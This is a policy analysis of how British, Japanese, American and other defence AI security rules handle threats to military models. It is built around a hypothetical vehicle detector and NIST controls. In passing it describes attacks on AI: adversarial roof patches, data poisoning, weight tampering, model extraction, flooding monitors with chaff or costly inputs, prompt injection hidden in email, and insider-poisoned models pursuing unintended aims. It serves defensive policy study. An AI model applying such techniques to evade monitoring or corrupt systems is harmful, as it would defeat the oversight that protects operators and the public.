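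Under the same measure, states should also check, for example by monitoring, that updates to models that keep learning after deployment have not degraded critical safety features. The sentence on these models does not mention security, although an opponent has repeated chances to poison a model that keeps learning from new footage.

The British principle is that AI systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". It does not mention safety, which the directive covers in a separate part. The UK Ministry of Defence defines each term. "Robust" means able to respond appropriately to inputs outside the intended design. "Secure" covers hostile action, accidental loss of data and the effects of connecting AI to other systems. Deleting training footage by mistake is therefore a security failure under the British definition, but not under the narrower one above.

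The directive requires security analyses to cover poisoned data and misleading inputs that opponents use to induce a wrong output. The roof patch is such an input, so a British team must treat it as a security problem, not just as a quirk of computer vision.

The British duties vary in strength. Teams must analyse reasonable threats, put appropriate guards in place and tell the risk owner, the official who answers for the risk, about every known vulnerability that remains. They "should" also minimise the openings for an attacker as far as is reasonably practicable, which is a weaker requirement. A team that discovers a patch problem could therefore decide that no practical fix exists, report it and still comply. This is sensible for flaws that nobody knows how to remove cleanly. But a team that tests very little will know of few vulnerabilities to report, and the duty to analyse threats is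 the only safeguard against this.

The 2024 framework for trustworthy AI from India's defence ministry covers all four terms in two principles, "reliability and robustness" and "safety and security", though a project could satisfy either principle with evidence for only one of its two terms. In Australia, the duty to test security applies to staff through the Declaration, which the 2026 policy implements.

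Australia's more distinctive contribution is the Accountable Officer. Staff must document each handover between officers, so a known weakness to patches should not be forgotten when a project office passes the detector to a squadron. The British directive similarly requires the receiving organisation's senior officer for responsible AI to understand and accept the risk. Both rules help only if somebody looked for the weakness before the handover.

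| Text | Qualities in the same principle or measure | Treatment of the others |
|---|---|---|
| US principle "reliable" (2020) | Safety, security, effectiveness | Reliability is the heading; no mention of robustness |
| NATO principle "reliability" (2021) | Safety, security, robustness | Reliability is the heading |
| Political Declaration, testing measure (2023) | Safety, security, effectiveness | No mention of reliability or robustness |
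| UK principle "reliability" (2022), repeated in JSP 936 | Reliability, robustness, security | Safety has separate rules |
| India's framework (2024) | Reliability with robustness; safety with security | All four appear |
| Japan's guideline, item B-5 (2025) | Reliability, effectiveness, security | Safety is item B-6; robustness appears only in the appendix |

Translation blurs the terms further because the Spanish *seguridad* and the Chinese *anquan* can each mean either safety or security. A reader of an English version may therefore misjudge whether the original distinguished between the two.

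### Japan's procedure for research and development

Japan's 2025 guideline applies two sets of requirements through a sequence of reviews. Requirement A is legal and political, and applies to the idea for a system before anyone builds it. The armed forces must be able to use the proposed system lawfully (A-1), and it must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates with no human involvement (A-2).

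Requirement B is technical. Its seven items cover human responsibility (B-1), the operator's understanding (B-2), fairness (B-3), verifiability and transparency (B-4), reliability and validity (B-5), safety (B-6) and compliance with the law (B-7). Japan's Ministry of Defense explains that Requirement B is meant to confirm that a prototype can keep satisfying Requirement A once it is in service. Security matters to that purpose even where the guideline does not make the connection. For example, a missile that satisfies the legal principle of distinction on paper because it can tell a tank from a bus may not satisfy it in use if an opponent can make it confuse the two.

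The ministry first classifies a project as low-risk if the AI's output doesn't affect any function of the wider system with destructive capability. Any other project must pass the legal and policy review before it starts, and is then classified as high-risk. One example of high-risk work in The Japan News' *Japan Govt Unveils Guidelines for Managing AI-Incorporated Defense Systems* (2025) is a missile launch in which AI helps to identify the target.

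A high-risk project then faces a technical review before it begins, before design approval, before testing and before operation. For a vehicle detector that guides a missile, reviewers could ask at the first review where the training footage will come from, while the team can still change supplier cheaply. At design approval, they could ask who will be able to alter the weights or the detection threshold. Before testing, they could check that the test plan includes deliberate attacks as well as bad weather, and before operation they could read the results. The guideline does not assign these questions to particular stages, but a single review at the end would come too late for most of them.

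Low-risk projects skip both reviews, and the project office instead assesses itself against the same Requirement B questions at suitable moments, such as progress meetings. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a short set of slides from Japan's Ministry of Defense, labels the approach with reviews "intensive" risk management and the self-assessment "basic" risk management.

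Some projects were under way before the guideline existed. The same slides list AI for unmanned aircraft (fiscal 2022 to 2027) and an unmanned combat-support vessel (2024 to 2030). The ministry decides case by case how far the guideline applies to such projects, taking their progress into account. Checking who labelled the training data may be expensive for an office that has already collected it.

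### What a project must do to pass B-5

Item B-5 requires a project to evaluate reliability, effectiveness and security through testing from various perspectives, and to keep operation at acceptable levels throughout the system's life. The table of review questions is looser than this requirement. Only one of the five questions under B-5 concerns security: "Have security control measures for the AI system been considered?" A security control is a specific safeguard, such as an integrity check or an access rule.

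A team that has considered a safeguard may not have installed it, let alone shown that it works. For example, two teams might each build a detector for a missile. One attacks its own model with hundreds of adversarial patches, finds that 40% of them succeed, and adds a radar sensor as a cross-check. The other discusses patches in a meeting, decides that the enemy is unlikely to use them, and records the decision. Both can truthfully say that they considered safeguards against patches.

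Reviewers who wanted more from the second team could point to the opening words of B-5, which require testing. But B-5 sets no maximum rate of successful attacks, no minimum set of safeguards and no list of attacks to try. It leaves the details of the review procedure to separate rules, so how strict it is depends on those rules and on the people who apply them.

The word "considered" may also be less significant than it appears. The English text is a provisional translation, and the same verb appears in questions about realistic test data and legal compliance, which the ministry presumably does not regard as optional. But the wording is firmer elsewhere. The B-5 question on connected equipment is whether the design is good enough to keep that equipment reliable, and the question on upkeep is whether engineers have designed the system for easy maintenance. The ministry could have used similar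 wording if it wanted proof of security.

The appendix gives a better idea of what a conscientious team would do. It offers examples from a toolkit that the Pentagon's AI office published, which is mostly free, open-source software. One is a framework for threat modelling, in which a team lists what an attacker might want, where the attacker could get in and what would stop them. For the vehicle detector, the entry points would range from the contractor who labels the footage to the operator's screen, and a useful threat model would lead to changes in the design.

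Another tool is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that generates attacks on a model and calculates how often they succeed. The ministry says it covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, and works on images, audio, video and tables. A team could use it to find the patch that most reduces the detector's score, retrain the model on images with that patch, and attack again with a different patch.

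The ministry's description of the toolbox does not mention prompt injection, so a team testing a language model would need other tests for it. The appendix also suggests a library that can detect drift and some adversarial inputs while a system is running. All these tools are "reference information", so a project can ignore them without breaching the guideline.

### A low-risk model that is worth attacking

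Japan's Ministry of Defense bases its line between high and low risk on the debate about lethal autonomous weapons. It defines high-risk systems as those that need intensive management in light of that debate, so the classification depends on how much direct harm the AI could do. Attackers, however, care about what they could gain by interfering with a system.

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's basic policy on AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), names seven priority fields: target detection, intelligence analysis, command and control, logistics, unmanned systems, cybersecurity and office work. Logistics, cybersecurity, office work and much intelligence analysis would normally count as low-risk under the 2025 guideline, since their output does not control a weapon.

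A military might use a model to forecast how many spare parts each depot will need. In this example, six depots each use 100 parts a month, and headquarters divides 600 parts among them in proportion to the forecasts. An attacker gets into one depot's records and doubles the figures for its past use. Headquarters then sends that depot about 171 parts and the other five about 86 each, 14% less than they need. The shortage occurs without any weapon misfiring, and it looks like ordinary bad planning until aircraft start missing flights.

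The same model's forecasts are also worth stealing. A sudden rise in the fuel forecast for one port could reveal to an enemy where a fleet is going before it sails. The enemy would want the forecasts to stay accurate, so a project office that tested only their accuracy would not notice the theft.

The rule has a different weakness when applied to intelligence models. Suppose a program scans satellite images and produces a daily map of enemy vehicles. Analysts read the map, and an officer elsewhere uses their report to choose targets. The map affects what the force destroys, but only through the analysts' report and the officer's decision. The guideline's test is whether the AI affects destructive functions "within the system in which the equipment is included", so an office could reasonably rate the map as low-risk. Yet an enemy who erased a column of tanks from the map would protect them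 from attack without tampering with any weapon.

The split is defensible because the ministry has few specialists and an error in a missile can kill someone before anyone notices. Analysts also check the map, whereas the missile may have no such check. Low-risk projects still have to answer the security question, but nobody outside the project reviews the answer, so a project office under pressure to deliver has little reason to look for problems.

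The British directive treats the logistics model differently. Its scope includes AI that supports logistics planning, so the compulsory security analysis applies even though the model controls no weapon. Projects with a minor or moderate ethical risk can be approved within their own part of the ministry, while those with a severe or critical risk go to the second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The security duties still apply at the lower risk levels. The directive excludes common office tools whose output carries little risk, and leaves their secure use to the user. A writing assistant that reads incoming email might therefore be excluded, although email is an obvious place to hide a prompt injection.

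Japan could close most of its own gap by also classifying each model by how much an opponent would gain from stealing from it or corrupting it. If that gain were high, even a model that forecasts parts would get a security review, without being classed as a weapon. The guideline also applies mainly to prototypes in research and development, so the ministry would need another rule for logistics programs it buys ready-made.

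### What the Defence AI Vision adds

In its Defence AI Vision of 27 November 2026, Japan's defence ministry writes that AI "must not become a new vulnerability", according to *Japón ampliará el uso militar de la IA* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The ministry warns that attackers may target military AI or manipulate its data, and it requires protection for digital infrastructure and for the models and algorithms the Self-Defense Forces use.

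That requirement, as reported, applies whether or not a model affects a weapon, so it would cover both the parts forecast and the intelligence map. It also lists models and algorithms separately from the infrastructure around them, so securing the servers alone would not be enough. But it is a general duty, with no reported test of when protection is adequate.

Most of the Vision's emphasis is on matters other than security. The first of its five principles is that humans hold judgement and responsibility, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針* (2026), a Japanese news report. The Straits Times compares this with the 2024 policy, which required only that humans be involved. UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*, which relays a report in The Japan Times, lists safety, reliability, transparency and accountability among the qualities the ministry wants. That list does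 not include security, although the warning about vulnerability appears elsewhere in the document.

Human command offers some protection against manipulation, but less than its prominence suggests. The Vision tells staff not to accept AI recommendations blindly, and an officer can question a recommendation that looks strange. But the officer has no reason to ask about a truck that a manipulated system leaves off the screen.

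The Vision also calls on the ministry to avoid depending too heavily on particular technologies, products or suppliers. Ministries often cite cost and national control as reasons for this, but it also has a security benefit. Using detectors from two suppliers can stop a single adversarial patch from working against a whole fleet, if the detectors do not share a weakness. However, the ministry then has to check two suppliers instead of one.

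Some of the plans could make a breach more damaging. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi described data as a strategic asset and said that the ministry would set up unified management of AI and data and break down barriers between the army, navy and air force, according to *Nhật Bản công bố "Tầm nhìn AI Quốc phòng"*, a report by the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV. Shared data can produce better models, and it lets one security team watch the whole collection. But a thief who gets in can also take more, and one batch of poisoned images could reach models in all three services. The implementation plan Koizumi promised, or a revised version of the 2025 guideline, would be the natural place to turn the warning about vulnerability into specific work.

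### Secure use and speed at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's 2020 principles listed security as one of several things to test under "reliable", which was one of five principles of equal rank. Its January 2026 AI strategy, issued under Hegseth, made secure use a core part of what the department means by responsible AI and made faster adoption a leading aim.

The new definition lets security staff present their work as central to responsible AI. But several of the older principles supported security without using the word. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves strangely. Traceability gives investigators the records they need to find out who supplied a set of false labels, so a department that neglected those records would find it harder to investigate an attack, even if it kept the word "secure".

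"Secure use" could also mean something narrower than a secure system. Staff might use the vehicle detector securely in the ordinary sense, on an approved network with strong passwords and careful control of the footage. But if somebody had poisoned its training data two years earlier, it would still miss the trucks the attacker chose.

Replacing models quickly can both weaken and strengthen security. Suppose thorough attack testing takes six weeks and the department replaces its model every eight. The force must then spend six of every eight weeks using either the previous model or one that hasn't been fully tested. But quick replacement also lets engineers remove known flaws, and an adversarial patch that the enemy tuned to the old model's weights may fail on the new one. How far that helps is uncertain, because similar models often share weaknesses. *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI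 Guidelines at End-Nov* reports that Koizumi named a similar balance, between the rapid spread of AI and greater safety, as one of the Vision's three pillars.

### Whether a principle constrains anyone

A sceptic can argue that principles like these constrain nothing, because it is hard to name anything that "AI should be secure" rules out. A project manager who proposes to skip a detector's patch tests because the money has run out can still claim to take security seriously. The principle has no deadline, no threshold and no named official who can refuse approval. Later leaders can also change the emphasis, as Hegseth did in January 2026.

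Defenders of principles reply that critics judge them too early. A principle gives officials agreed wording, which they must later define and turn into orders and contracts. Their best example is Britain, where the Ministry of Defence published the single sentence about AI being reliable, robust and secure in 2022. In 2024 the ministry copied that sentence word for word into JSP 936, defined each term, and added compulsory duties to analyse threats, guard against them and report any that remained. Teams that hire AI suppliers must also make those suppliers show they are competent to deliver. A manager who skips the threat analysis now breaches an order that grew out of the 2022 sentence.

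The British case shows that a principle can lead to firm duties, though the principle may not have been necessary. The ministry had security rules for software long before 2022, and JSP 936 tells teams to apply them alongside its own. Officials might have added data poisoning to those rules anyway once researchers had shown that it worked. The principle probably had some influence on where the new duties went. Because "secure" stood beside "reliable" in a policy on AI, JSP 936 had to explain what security meant for a model as well as for a network.

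Japan's guideline weakens the duty at the review stage, whereas in Britain the duty became firmer as it moved from principle to procedure. The Declaration, which Japan endorsed, requires rigorous testing of security. The opening of B-5 in Japan's guideline still requires testing, but the question for reviewers is whether a team has considered its safeguards.

The Japan News reports that Japan's reviews depend on defence companies disclosing their algorithms and other relevant information, and that in June 2025 the ministry had not yet agreed with them how this would work. Unless contracts require companies to hand over their attack tests, reviewers may have to take their word that they considered security.

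## Security controls: from principle to engineering requirement

Japan's reviewers ask whether a project has considered its security controls, and a project office can answer yes without showing them anything. A reviewer learns more by asking for evidence of a specific control. If engineers claim that nobody can alter the vehicle detector's weights without permission, they should be able to produce a list of the people who have permission, a record of every change, and a fingerprint of the approved file.

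American government security staff choose such safeguards from a catalogue that NIST maintains, which gives each control a code. SI-7 calls for checks on the integrity of software and information, SI-4 for system monitoring, and CA-8 for penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with the owner's consent. NIST designed most of the catalogue for ordinary computer systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply the catalogue to AI. The first version appeared in July 2024, and the second, dated 14 July 2025, added controls for assessing the model as well as the computers around it.

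### From a mission to a list of controls

The guide supplements the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure that a standing Pentagon instruction requires for the department's systems. Staff prepare, categorise the system, select controls, put them in place, assess them, obtain authorisation and then monitor the system.

To categorise a system, its owner and team rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high for each. Higher ratings require more controls. These ratings can go out of date as the system's outputs accumulate. One detection of a truck at a crossroads is hardly secret, but a year of detections shows where the force has been looking. The Department of Defense therefore recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least whenever the system comes up for re-authorisation.

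The ratings determine a standard list of controls, which the team tailors by adding some and leaving out others. The team must record each change in the system's security plan so that it is visible to the authorising official, who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Tailoring doesn't allow a team to skip a step or accept a risk it cannot manage.

### Two layers and one authorisation

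The guide divides an AI system into the infrastructure layer and the model. The infrastructure layer is everything that hosts the model, such as computers, storage, networks and supporting software. The model is the trained program. For the vehicle detector, the ground station is part of the infrastructure layer and the file of weights is part of the model.

Only the infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate. The model goes through a shorter procedure called Assess Only, which the Pentagon uses for components that are not standalone systems. The team records where the model came from, how it was trained, the results of its security scans and tests, and a list of its software components. This evidence goes into the infrastructure's file. An assessor reviews the whole file and passes it to the authorising official, who makes a single decision.

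This division is useful because models can change more often than the systems they run on. A force might replace its detector every few months but keep the same ground station for years, and re-examining the station's locks and network cables each time would waste effort. The model can also inherit the station's protections, such as disk encryption, so its developers don't have to build their own, but it then inherits any weaknesses in them too.

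If the model runs on chips aboard the drone, the Department of Defense still wants the model's evidence in the file that covers the onboard computer, whether that computer has its own authorisation or has only passed an assessment. A weapon system has to go through the full seven steps and also comply with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

The guide states that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. This wording could leave some attacks unaddressed. An adversarial patch on a truck's roof, for example, shows up in testing as a fall in performance, so an official could leave it to the test engineers. The engineers, who measure accuracy in ordinary conditions, could treat it as a security matter. The better reading is that the official must weigh it, because the patch is an evasion attack and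 the guide lists evasion as a threat.

### Threats and the controls listed against them

The Department of Defense drew its list of threats largely from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, supplemented it with interviews inside the department, and grouped the threats by stage of a system's life. Supply-chain compromise has its own list. The other four threats during development are poisoning, unauthorised access, faulty configuration, and theft of training data to build a substitute model. An attacker can poison a system by adding false data to the original set, altering the data or labels already there, or interfering with the learning process.

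The list for systems in use is much longer, with 23 entries that include evasion, model extraction, denial of service and injection attacks. The guide lists three threats under monitoring: evasion, flooding the system with junk inputs, or "chaff", and "cost harvesting", in which an attacker sends inputs that are expensive to process. An attacker can aim the last two at the monitoring itself, raising its cost so that the owner may eventually do less of it.

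Each list comes with a general remedy. All 23 threats to systems in use have the same one, a short paragraph that recommends controlling configurations, identifying users, encrypting data, planning for failures, scanning and monitoring. Separate tables list the controls to consider and mark whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. They include about 200 controls for development, about 120 for use and five for monitoring. A team can look up the controls for a given stage, but the tables do not show which control would stop a particular attack. The pairings below are therefore based on what each control does.

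| Attack on the vehicle detector | Relevant control | How it helps | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker alters the stored weights | SI-7, integrity checks | Compares the file with an approved fingerprint | A change made before anyone took the fingerprint |
| A contractor labels tanks as buses | AU-10, non-repudiation | Ties each label to the person who made it | The false labels, until somebody suspects them |
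| Someone raises the detection threshold to 0.99 | CM-5, restrictions on changes | Limits who can alter the setting | An insider who has permission |
| An intruder queries the model in order to copy it | SI-4, monitoring | Flags an unusual number or pattern of queries | Queries to a captured drone that no longer reports back |
| An enemy recovers a crashed drone | SC-28(1), encryption of stored data | Makes the weights unreadable without a key | A key left in the memory of a running device |
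| An attacker breaks into the ground station | CA-8, penetration testing | Finds some routes in before the enemy does | Any route the testers missed |
| An enemy sends a malformed image to crash the software | SI-10, input validation | Rejects files in the wrong format | A normal image of a truck with a patch |

The guide's table for development includes SI-7 and CA-8, marked for both the infrastructure and the model, but its table for use omits them. The standard list of controls for a sensitive system may require them at every stage anyway. But a team that relied on the guide's table for use could fingerprint the weights when the model left the laboratory and never check them again, which would leave one less control against someone swapping the file later at the ground station. A careful team would repeat the check each time the software loads the model and include the files around the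 weights, since an attacker can hide instructions there too.

### The vehicle detector from training to retirement

The engineers first need an authorised place to train the model. Access rules let each labeller open only the frames assigned to them, and logs record every change. The team can also require two people to approve any change to the training code, and can cut the training network off from the rest of the department. These controls would make it hard for an outsider to add poisoned frames. They do much less against a contractor who labels some of the footage falsely, because the contractor has permission to write labels. The team needs other ways to catch this, including checks on suppliers and on the origin of the data.

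When training ends, staff scan the software for known vulnerabilities. If a scan finds one rated high or critical, administrators must fix the infrastructure and engineers must then retest the model. The retest is needed even though the model's weights haven't changed, because a security update to the software that resizes video frames, for example, could alter every image slightly. If that lowered a truck's score from 0.61 to 0.59, below the threshold of 0.6, the truck would no longer appear on the operator's screen.

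If a defect cannot be fixed in time, the authorising official can refuse to let the system operate or accept the risk in writing. An accepted defect goes into a plan of action and milestones, which records the problem, what the team will do about it and by when. For instance, if the supplier of the video decoder needs three months to repair a serious flaw, the team might isolate the decoder from the rest of the ground station and enter the repair date in the plan. If steps were skipped or the evidence is too thin, the system can receive only a limited authorisation with conditions.

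These plans work well for flaws that somebody knows how to repair, but nobody can set a date for repairing a detector's weakness to roof patches. The team could set and meet milestones for adding a radar sensor or retraining on images with patches, and another patch might still succeed. The Department of Defense wants teams to track unmitigated risks and close them, but an honest plan for this risk would probably have to stay open for as long as the detector flies.

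Once the detector is in use, staff monitor it and review its controls at least once a year. An authorising official may agree to leave a system unmonitored, but has to justify this in the action plan and in a formal exception to policy. Monitoring seems less orderly in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is much easier to plan before a system is finished, and the guide calls for security planning from the start.

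A detector that is retrained because it has drifted goes through part of the process again. The Department of Defense advises teams to define the conditions for retraining before a system enters service. A team might decide to retrain whenever the detector misses more than 8% of the trucks in a hand-checked sample. Putting a new model into an approved system does not normally require a new authorisation, but cybersecurity staff still have to scan and assess the model and add the results to the file. The authorising official can demand a fresh decision if the risk has changed.

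An enemy might exploit a retraining rule by driving oddly painted trucks past the drone. This could push the miss rate over 8% and then influence the footage used to train the next model. The guide lists continued training after deployment among its threats, and the controls for development would apply again to the new footage. But those controls protect footage only after the drone has recorded it, so they don't affect what the enemy drives past the camera.

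When the detector is retired, the team has to dispose of the training data, the weights, the test results and the software packages that contained the model. If these are in a commercial cloud, where the team cannot shred the disks, it destroys the encryption keys instead. Old weights remain dangerous because the next detector may have been trained on much of the same footage, so an enemy could use the retired model to design patches that work against its successor. The test results may be even more useful to an enemy, since they could include pictures of the patches that worked. Disposal does not remove copies that someone has already made by querying the model.

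### The attack that no control stops

None of the listed controls prevents an enemy truck from fooling the model with an adversarial patch on its roof. Access rules do not help because the crew is not using an account on the ground station. The fingerprint check finds nothing wrong because the model's weights have not changed. Input validation accepts the frame because it is a genuine image in the right format. A vulnerability scanner compares software with a public list of known flaws, which does not include this model's weakness to this pattern.

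Monitoring can pick up departures from normal behaviour, but only if they are noticeable. Staff would notice if every detector in a region suddenly reported no vehicles, but not if one detector missed a single truck on a quiet road. Penetration testers could discover the weakness if their instructions covered painted vehicles as well as computer networks, but the remaining controls cannot fix it.

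The Department of Defense acknowledges part of this in its discussion of supply chain threats, where it calls for testing AI in realistic, contested conditions to make sure that the protections work. A commander can learn from such tests how often the detector fails against the patches that the testers tried, but reducing that failure rate requires changes to the design. The controls are still worth having, because without them the enemy could steal the weights and use them to develop a much better patch, or could raise the detector's threshold and not need a patch.

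### Guidance that its users may adapt

The Department of Defense presents the guide as best practice and advice on tailoring controls. Users decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation in July 2025, but the department wants organisations to use it in annual reviews and, where feasible, when they upgrade a system. The department describes the guide's tables as a reasonable starting point rather than a complete analysis. There is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough.

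A team must obtain an authorisation whichever controls it chooses, but the authorising official decides what evidence is sufficient. One official might authorise the vehicle detector after tests in rain and fog, while another might refuse until the team had attacked it with a hundred adversarial patches. Both would be following the guide. There are good reasons for this flexibility, since a model that sorts invoices doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that guides a missile. But a supplier cannot know in advance what will satisfy a given official, and an official who wants to approve a system quickly can easily do so.

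Applying this kind of advice also requires people who can interpret it. KJZZ reports that officials in the survey wanted better access to staff who knew the department's guidelines on responsible AI. The office that manages training on those guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three posts by February 2026. The cybersecurity guide is separate from the guidelines but refers readers to the responsible-AI toolkit for much of the detail on testing and retraining.

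In one area, following the guide has since become a condition of use. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, allows staff to use AI tools in developing the department's proprietary software only if the tools are explicitly authorised and their makers followed the "AI cybersecurity requirements" that the guide defines. This is firmer than anything in the guide, but the guide lets readers choose among its controls, so a company selling a coding assistant could reasonably ask which of the 200 or so development controls it has to meet. The instruction does not cover early research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use, so a laboratory version of the vehicle detector could be exempt for some time.

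### What Congress added in Section 1512

Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. The text in AGORA lists seven threats the policy must address: model serialization attacks, model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. In a serialization attack, an attacker hides malicious code in a saved model file, and the code runs when an engineer loads the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that causes a language model to bypass its restrictions.

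The policy must also cover security throughout a system's life, recognised industry frameworks, staff training, and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. These standards could fill the largest gap in the 2025 guide. If the department set a minimum number of attack tests for each class of system, two authorising officials could no longer ask for completely different evidence.

The seven named threats do not include evasion. The list is not exhaustive, and the standards have to protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which could be read broadly enough to cover a truck painted to evade detection. A narrower reading would exclude it, because the crew has manipulated only its own vehicle, not the system. The list also omits data poisoning, although the Congressional Research Service mentions it in its summary of the section. The phrases about corruption and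 supply-chain attacks probably cover most cases of data poisoning.

*Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, makes a broader case for the section. It argues that a malicious insider could use poisoned data to make a model pursue aims its commanders never intended, and that controls against tampering therefore also reduce the risk of losing control of a capable system. The attack would work in the same way as an ordinary backdoor, but the hidden behaviour would be more complex than failing to detect a truck.

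Congress also asked for a report by 31 August 2026 on how well the department's current practices work. The report must identify gaps, assess commercial tools for protecting AI while it runs, and examine the risks from AI software that staff use, authorised or not, including models from foreign countries of concern.

There is no public trace of either the policy or the report. Three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due. The Department of War's public library of technology policies lists the 2025 guide but nothing that corresponds to Section 1512. The list was updated after the policy's deadline, since it includes a memo on the Pentagon's July 2026 suspension of part of a cybersecurity certification programme. The department's new software instruction, which took effect in September, also refers to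 the guide. This does not prove that the secretary missed the deadlines. The library keeps some policy memos behind a staff login, and the report was due to go to two congressional committees, which have no obligation to publish it. But even if the policy exists, suppliers and outside researchers can make little use of it while it remains unpublished.

Some of the elements Section 1512 requires, including training, have begun to appear. In *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, Vincent (2026) reported in November on plans to train the department's cyber workforce in AI. Section 1515 of the same act separately calls for AI in the department's cybersecurity training. But teaching staff to use AI does not necessarily teach them to spot a tampered model, so such training could satisfy Section 1515 without doing much to meet Section 1512.

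According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a team created under Section 1533 has until June 2027 to complete a framework for assessing the models that the Pentagon builds or buys, with security requirements and testing procedures. The law firm was unsure how far a Biden-era risk framework would shape the new framework. The Biden-era framework may now be of little help. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the directive behind it and the associated guidance. One of the replacement's four aims is assurance, which includes protecting AI from unauthorised interference.

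### The risk management construct of September 2025

Two months after the second version of the guide, the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct and criticised the older framework for relying too much on static checklists and manual work. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. It favours automated checks, constant monitoring and reusing assessments across offices. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) describes it as a replacement for the older framework.

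So far it looks more like a reorganisation. The Department of Defense's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, maps the five phases onto the seven old steps. The design phase covers preparation, categorisation and control selection, and each of the other phases corresponds to one remaining step. Later documents still depend on the old framework. Executive Gov reports that a cyber testing manual in effect since February 2026 requires programmes to obtain authorisation decisions under it. The September 2026 software instruction also keeps the Assess Only procedure. A team with a vehicle detector therefore still needs authorised infrastructure and an assessed model.

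The change of pace could matter more than the new names. A yearly inspection is poorly suited to a model that engineers replace every eight weeks, whereas an automated check can compare the weights with their fingerprint every time the ground station starts. But automated checks tend to cover what a computer can count, such as failed logins, altered files and missing software updates. A dashboard cannot show the trucks that the detector missed unless somebody has an independent way of knowing they were there. An enemy column with painted roofs could therefore pass undetected while the dashboard showed no problems.

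In section 1521 of the 2026 act, Congress required mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted services. Deadlines could end needless delays, but an official who is short of time may be more inclined to authorise a system with conditions and leave its defects to be fixed later under an action plan. According to the 2025 guide, the department has yet to work out what an AI system must do to earn continuous authorisation, in which monitoring largely replaces periodic renewal.

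### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence used to rely on accreditation, in which a security specialist signed off a system much as an American authorising official does. In 2023 it began to replace this with Secure by Design, under which the people responsible for a programme are also responsible for its security risk from the first plans until disposal. Secure by Design covers military systems in general, and the AI directive JSP 936 adds duties specific to models, such as analysing poisoned data and misleading inputs.

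Under the British approach, a project leader cannot leave security for someone else to sign off, but the person responsible for the risk is usually also responsible for the budget and delivery date. If the vehicle detector fails its patch tests a month before delivery, an American official outside the project can refuse to authorise it. A British project leader has to be willing to delay their own programme, or answer to seniors who will insist on a delay.

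The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary and addresses organisations of every kind. Its thirteen principles range from staff awareness of AI threats to the disposal of data and models, and overlap a good deal with the Pentagon's guide. They are easier to read than a table of 200 controls. They also treat a major system update as a new version that needs testing again, whereas the Pentagon leaves more to the judgement of the authorising official. But the code doesn't include a checklist for inspectors, so a British defence team would have to turn its principles into specific safeguards, or write them into a contract, before an inspector could check compliance.

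### Why ordinary flaws matter more as AI learns to hack

An attacker who breaks into the ground station can defeat the vehicle detector without knowing anything about machine learning, by replacing the weights, raising the threshold or deleting detections from the list. The infrastructure layer is supposed to keep attackers out, and its strength depends on how hard it is to find and exploit flaws in ordinary software.

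AI models are making it easier to exploit software vulnerabilities. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its Mythos model could find ways to do this. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, classed such models as "cyber weapons". An executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse through which companies can volunteer to have the Pentagon scan their systems before release. Michael said that developers of such models could give the government 30 days to examine them, during which it might also find weak points in places such as hospitals and electricity grids. This voluntary arrangement offers no protection against a model that a hostile state builds for itself.

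Faster attacks especially undermine the action plans. An official who accepts a serious flaw for 90 days assumes that no enemy will exploit it in that time. That is reasonable if a skilled team would need six months to find a way in, but if an AI model can find one in a week, the detector is exposed for the other 83 days. Annual reviews become less useful for the same reason. Plans that assumed slower attacks may need shorter deadlines, or the official may have to take a system offline that could safely have kept running a few years ago.

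Defenders can use the same models to search their own code, and they have advantages an attacker lacks, including the source code and permission to test. But after finding a flaw, they still have to write a fix, check it, and install it on every ground station and drone, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. They also have to test the detector again in case the fix has changed its scores.

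The Pentagon is also using AI to write more of the software that it has to defend. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that under the September instruction developers remain fully accountable for AI-generated code, which counts as unverified until they have checked it. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. If an AI assistant rewrote the part of the ground station that stores the detection threshold, a developer would have to check for mistakes that let an ordinary user change the threshold. Staff may not paste non-public code into outside AI services, because an enemy could use its own model to search a leaked copy.

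Michael said in June that monthly users of these tools had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. Each account is another that an intruder might take over, and many belong to people with no reason to think about the security of a vehicle detector on the same network.

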